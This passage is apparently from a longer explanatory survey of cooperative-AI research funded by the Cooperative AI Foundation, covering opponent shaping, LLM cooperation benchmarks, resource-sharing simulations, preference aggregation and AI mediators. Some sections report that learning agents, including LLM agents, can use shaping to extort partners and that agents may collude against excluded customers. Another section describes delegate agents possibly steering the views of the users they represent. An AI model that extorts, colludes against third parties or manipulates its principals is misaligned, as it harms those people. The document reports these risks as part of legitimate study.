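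In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners mostly ended up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while pairs of LOLA learners learned to play tit for tat. LOLA also earned more than a naive learner when the two met, and had the highest average return in a tournament against other learning algorithms. Agents had a reason to switch from naive learning to LOLA, and gained nothing more by trying to out-anticipate a LOLA opponent. In this game, and among learning rules of this type, LOLA comes close to having all three properties CAIF wants.

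When both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022), which Foerster co-wrote, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push learners away from stable outcomes they have already reached.

The more serious concern is extortion, because nothing in the update favours an equal split. In the example, once B's agent has learned to cooperate, A's agent can reciprocate just over half the time. B's agent still does best by always cooperating, which gets it about 1.5 per round, compared with 1 for always defecting. A's agent gets about 4, more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation.

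Shaping can also settle a disagreement about where to coordinate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* gives the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. A player who always chooses Stravinsky teaches a learning partner that choosing Bach is never rewarded, and so always gets the concert it prefers. CAIF considers opponent shaping potentially dual-use, and says it won't fund work if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit.

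Researchers have since extended the method to harder settings. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced Shaper, the first method to succeed in mixed-motive games with long time horizons and actions that unfold over many steps. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted shaping to language models and found that LLM agents could influence each other's learning through interaction alone. These extensions make the technique more useful for both cooperation and extortion.

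### Comparing four mechanisms

A cooperation mechanism is a rule or service added to an interaction so that cooperating becomes each agent's best choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared four such mechanisms using the same models and games. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points.

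The models played four social dilemmas:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs slightly different from those above.
- **A public goods game**, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a pool that grows by half and is then split equally.
- **The traveler's dilemma**, in which two sellers choose a price from $2 to $5. Both earn 5 if both charge $5, but a seller who undercuts to $4 earns 6, and the same logic drives the price down to $2.
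- **A trust game**, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, players kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds, and each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. In one version they saw their partner's recent record, and in a fuller version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or contract, and one was chosen by vote.

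Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to an equilibrium, each of the four mechanisms can support that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating at any point, even after someone else has deviated. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

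In the proof, everyone plays their part in the preferred outcome, and if anyone deviates, all return to the old equilibrium. Under the contract, each player pays a large enough sum to every other player who does their part, so the payments cancel if all comply. The reputation strategy labels players good or bad. A player becomes bad by defecting against a good partner, but not by defecting against a bad one. To apply these labels, an agent must know whom its partner faced before, so the proof uses the fuller record.

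The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. The models differed greatly in how well they used each mechanism. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not calculated |
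| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity. Contracts worked well in every game, with scores from about 0.71 to 0.88. Repetition scored about 0.89 in the trust game but only 0.33 in the public goods game, where each player has to monitor two others.

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, 2026) suggests that legibility may explain the ranking, since a contract states its incentives openly, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation. The reputation results fit this explanation. Models did worse with the fuller record, and they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. However, the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on how to judge a record, so a better design might score higher.

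The last column of the table shows what happened under selection pressure. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of each model and simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o and the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection drove out the models that cooperated badly. This is encouraging, because users are likely to pick agents that earn more. But the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models, so it couldn't produce a new agent built to exploit the others. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents with fine-tuning or added software to future work.

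A contract can also raise total welfare while one of its signatories does badly, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude's average was below what it would have earned if everyone had defected, though the margin of error was very large. Tewolde and colleagues comment that Claude "can sometimes be overly nice" under contracts.

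The study has other limits. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the evidence comes from the aggregate results. The games are short and stylised, and the study tests one or two versions of each mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents may collude at the expense of others. The traveler's dilemma shows how easily this can happen, since "cooperation" there means two sellers keep their prices high, and the game leaves out their customers. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing its requirements, guarantees, test results and observed safety failures.

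CAIF has close ties to this study. Tewolde is one of its PhD fellows, Vincent Conitzer heads a lab it funds, and all five authors acknowledge its financial support. Their code is public, so others can check the results.

### Sharing a lake

People who share fisheries or pastures often work out their own rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tests whether LLM agents can do the same in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, from a full lake indefinitely. If it takes 60, the lake holds only 80 the next month. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture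 and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

In the 2024 results, which are now out of date, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Most models never did. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could.

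These failures probably had more to do with capability than with incentives. Even a selfish agent benefits if the lake lasts, and how long a model survived correlated closely with how often it chose a sustainable catch when asked on its own.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiments with three runs per setup in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and confirmed the main findings. They also found that stronger models in a mixed group could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that elected a leader did better than groups with an appointed leader or none. They usually elected agents oriented towards the group's reward.

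Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, went further and let agents make binding laws. Eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote laws as short programs, tested them and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. This gain is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. The figures also can't be compared with those from 2024, because Rehm's agents starve if they can't cover a need of seven units a round.

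When the lake couldn't feed everyone, laws raised survival only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely voted for it. In a controlled replay of one such law, they approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later. A shared treasury raised survival to 27.5%, mostly because agents passed laws to redistribute its contents instead of removing anyone. Agents that can write good rules may still fail to adopt them, and the way a vote is presented can decide the outcome.

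### Six grants

CAIF has made six grants for this kind of work, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. They total $933,574, £176,370 and €172,000.

| Recipients | Sum | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | USD 500,000 | 2021–2025 | Game theory for advanced agents |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | GBP 166,370 | 2021–2023 | Learning among other learners |
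| Akbir Khan, University College London | GBP 10,000 | 2023 | Scaling opponent shaping |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | EUR 172,000 | 2023–2025 | How cooperation arises without design |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | USD 140,000 | 2024 | Leaders who commit to a strategy |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, University of Washington | USD 293,574 | 2024–2026 | How norms emerge among agents |

Conitzer's lab helped produce CoopEval. The Oxford grant paid for Schroeder de Witt's post in Foerster's new lab. There, the two co-wrote *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which presents a method that doesn't require a model of how the other agent learns. Khan's small grant supported Shaper. Kleiman-Weiner, one of GovSim's lead authors, has a project that develops GovSim and similar environments to study how communication helps agents form and keep norms.

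Barfuss studies whether large groups of learning agents come to cooperate even though nobody designed them to. If they do, it would help in settings with no central designer. CAIF lists one output, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, a paper for the journal *PNAS*.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond. Tewolde and colleagues note that such a commitment can't by itself solve a one-shot social dilemma, because defecting remains the better choice for everyone else. In the Harvard project, however, the leader can be the game's designer, who can change the payoff from defecting. The 2026 joint call also gives designers a large role, as its areas of interest include infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment.

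## AI that helps people cooperate

CAIF's third priority concerns conflicts among people rather than among AI agents. In *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, CAIF asks for tools that help people with conflicting interests make collective decisions, tools for negotiation and conflict resolution, and tools for designing institutions and public services that help people cooperate. The last of these continues the 2020 paper's work on institutions. CAIF hopes that AI systems may be better than people at finding agreements that benefit everyone.

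To qualify, a tool must address the conflict of interests itself. If two countries are arguing over a river, for example, a program that searches for a division of water and money that both would accept could qualify, but one that only saves the diplomats time by summarising their position papers would not. CAIF gets many applications for tools like the second. It excludes most uses of text summarisation, image analysis, general data analysis and chatbots, as well as work on cooperation between one person and an AI system. It also doesn't expect to fund work on self-driving cars, social media or the efficiency of markets and companies, unless the researchers use one of these to test ideas that apply more widely. Products with significant commercial value rarely meet its neglectedness criterion.

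The problem must also be important. CAIF's examples are climate change, armed conflict, large-scale democracy and policymaking, and the design of institutions for a society full of AI agents. CAIF strongly encourages applicants to involve domain experts and, where possible, the people who would use the tool.

CAIF wants applicants to define what they count as a beneficial outcome, and says a comparison with human performance will often help. When interests conflict, most outcomes give somebody less than they wanted, so the definition of a good outcome partly determines who loses. The comparison with humans shows whether the AI system made a difference. If 60% of people accept a settlement the system proposed, it has helped only if fewer would have accepted a human mediator's proposal or reached a settlement on their own.

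CAIF's published lists include two grants for this priority, totaling $446,971. One deals with how to define a good outcome for a group, and the other with a practical problem in negotiation.

### Combining people's preferences

Ariel Procaccia of Harvard University received $233,264 for 2024–2025 to study how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. In the plan the Cooperative AI Foundation describes, the system first learns each person's preferences through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would explain the person's behaviour. It then combines the preferences into one policy, a rule for how to act in each situation, either by voting or by maximising Nash welfare. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each person.

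Adding up the utilities would be simpler, but the result depends on the scale used for each person:

| | First person | Second person | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Policy B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Policy A, second person's scale × 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 90 |
| Policy B, second person's scale × 10 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 160 |

At first, A has the larger sum and B has the larger product. Multiplying the second person's numbers by ten doesn't change what that person wants, but it gives B the larger sum. B still has the larger product because both products grow tenfold. This matters because a person whose rewards were all ten times larger would make the same choices, so behaviour doesn't reveal the scale.

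Behaviour doesn't reveal the zero point either, and moving it can change which option has the higher product, though not which has the higher sum. If each of the second person's original numbers rises by 10, A still has the higher sum, but the option with the higher product changes from B to A (99 against 56). Nash welfare therefore needs an agreed zero, such as what each person would get if the group reached no decision.

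*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), which CAIF partly funded, looks for methods that depend on neither the scale nor the zero point of people's rewards. It concentrates on voting and uses Nash welfare only to score the results. It also assumes that the system has already learned everyone's rewards accurately, so it leaves out the first step of the plan.

Voting requires people to rank the options, but there are far too many policies to rank individually. In a test by Alamdari and colleagues, 243 possible situations and six actions give about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even if each policy always takes the same action in a given situation. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, and together these descriptions fill a geometric shape. A policy's "rank" for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies the person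 likes less, which is also the chance that the person prefers it to a policy picked at random from the shape.

This measures fairness without a common scale. Suppose three people have to divide a chore and each wants to do as little as possible. Under an equal split, each does a third. A given person would do more than that in 4/9 of all possible divisions, so each prefers the equal split to that fraction of the alternatives. No other division does as well for all three, because somebody would have to do more than a third.

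Alamdari and colleagues prove that for any group there is a policy that every member finds at least as good as 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies, and that no higher guarantee is possible in general. The policy at the centre of the shape that represents all policies always meets this standard, because a known theorem of geometry shows that any flat cut through the centre leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. But this policy is chosen without regard to what people want, so it may be a poor choice. Their "max-quantile" algorithm therefore searches for the policy that makes the guaranteed share as high as possible.

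They tested several rules in a simulation in which an inspector can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five agents cares about a different warehouse. In the other, each of ten agents cares about a random selection of the warehouses. A lower Gini index is better because it means less inequality, and higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
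|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Maximising the sum nearly ignored one agent, but the test put this rule at a disadvantage because the agents' scales differed at random and the scoring then put everyone on the same scale. The comparison between the two best rules is more informative. With ten agents, max-quantile shared the benefits more equally, while the Borda count, which gives a policy points according to its rank for each person, achieved higher Nash welfare.

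Methods based on rankings also discard information that people may care about. If two people rank a policy equally low, someone who would lose their home under it counts the same as someone it would merely annoy. Voters can also sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Alamdari and colleagues expect this to be difficult when a system infers preferences from behaviour, because a person would have to change how they act to mislead it.

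No people took part in the test. CAIF's grant description also included subjective assessments of how the combined policy behaves, which would better test whether a group would accept it.

### Negotiating in humanitarian crises

The second grant gives Finale Doshi-Velez, also at Harvard, $213,707 for 2024–2027. Her project is meant to help teams negotiating in humanitarian crises, who may have to deal with several parties over many rounds. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the project will use language models to extract important facts from case files and reinforcement learning to work out which coalitions to build, and in what order. The researchers plan to test the method first with lay users in invented scenarios and then with teams of frontline negotiators.

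*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024) reports interviews with 13 frontline negotiators. They wanted help analysing cases and coming up with ideas, but worried about confidentiality and biased models. The researchers also tried ChatGPT-based planning tools on two real cases.

Doshi-Velez has since co-written a benchmark on what to agree on first. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models a negotiation as a series of deals between pairs of parties. In each deal, the parties may commit to certain actions, and they can't take a commitment back. Payoffs come only at the end and depend on which goals the commitments have achieved. Some of the games come from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise.

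Suppose an aid convoy needs permission from both an army and a militia. The army's permission is worth nothing until the militia agrees too, so a negotiator who judges each deal by its immediate value will see no reason to seek it. One who looks further ahead may make concessions to get it. But if each permission let half the aid through, judging each deal by its immediate value would work well.

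Benac and colleagues compared negotiating methods based on different assumptions about what will happen after a deal. One counts only the immediate payoff, another assumes that the goals a party wants will be achieved anyway, and a third allows for other parties carrying out credible threats. None was best in every type of game, which suggests that a single negotiating strategy would be a poor basis for a tool. However, the tests are far from a real crisis because every party knows exactly what the others want, although the benchmark can also hide this information.

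The study compares negotiated outcomes with what happens if nobody negotiates, not with what human negotiators achieve. It also scores a method by the total gain across all parties so, as with policies A and B, a method can score well even if one party does badly. That would matter a great deal if that party were the people who need the aid.

### An AI mediator compared with people

The best-known comparison with human performance is a 2024 study in *Science* by Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which CAIF didn't fund. They studied an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group can agree on. (The mediators in the previous section were programs that acted for other AI agents.) Participants in the United Kingdom each wrote their opinion on an issue. The mediator drafted a group statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it in response.

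The P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination* reports that the study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. The study meets CAIF's request for a human baseline and defines success clearly but narrowly. People can prefer a statement because it is well written, and agreeing with it doesn't oblige anyone to give anything up. A negotiator has to find terms that people will keep to when they lose something by doing so.

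Later work has tried to make such statements fairer. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to possible statements to maximise Nash welfare, the product of the participants' expected utilities. A statement that one person finds worthless therefore can't win just because everyone else rates it highly.

### Sending an agent instead

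An AI mediator can handle many opinions, but people still need time to write them. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, 2026 Cooperative AI Research Fellows, tried to remove this limit with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. CAIF's Lewis Hammond co-authored the study of the site.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe how it works:

1. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory.
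2. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough about the user's views.
3. It writes an opinion for the user, and may also propose a statement for the whole group.
4. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule picks the winner.
5. The user can change anything the agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

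The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues analysed it. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The opinions may have reflected the underlying language model's tendencies more than the users' views, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

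Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. They used two language models to rate how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method was rated the most representative, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between the two qualities because specific proposals give people more to object to. But the two judges disagreed sharply about whether the specific statements were representative. One chose them over a plain summary 26% of the time and the other 87%, so asking the users would have been a better test.

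### Manipulation, legitimacy and taking part

An agent that represents someone has a good deal of influence. Low and Duys (2026), in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a proposal to ban social media for under-15s. A parent may lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Users can also manipulate the process by sending several agents or telling their agent to take a more extreme position than their own.

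The main safeguard in Habermolt is that users can correct their agents, but few do. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. They want agents to get better at recognising when they are guessing, and they want deliberations to matter enough that people come back.

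Team Mirai, a Japanese political party founded in 2025, has a stricter safeguard. Citizens describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. In its account of a Seoul workshop on AI and democracy, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports that the party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it is accurate. A compulsory check is harder to neglect than an optional one, but it takes up the citizen's time on every submission, and the reason for delegating was to save time.

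Correcting the agent doesn't fully answer the objection about legitimacy, because even an agent that predicts someone's vote perfectly has no mandate to cast it. Low and Duys accept this, and say agents will need new technical and social infrastructure before they can act responsibly for people. They also accept that much of the value of deliberation comes from taking part, because people sharpen their views and learn civic habits by arguing. For this reason, some participants in Seoul thought AI would help citizens' assemblies more by improving how members deliberate than by including more people.

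Low and Duys reply that they want to use agents for decisions in which people currently have no say because bringing them together would cost too much. This is a good answer where people would have no say without an agent, but a weaker one if agents start to replace meetings that would otherwise have taken place. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued at the workshop that competition will push governments and companies to remove people from decisions as AI improves. He put the chance of things going well at about one in five.

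At the end of the workshop, participants voted on 33 statements. They most strongly rejected the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail when they face real political incentives. Only 57 people voted, but many of them build or study such tools. Team Mirai's record is consistent with their doubts. The party has won seats in both houses of Japan's parliament, but many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, and on divisive issues it holds a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus.
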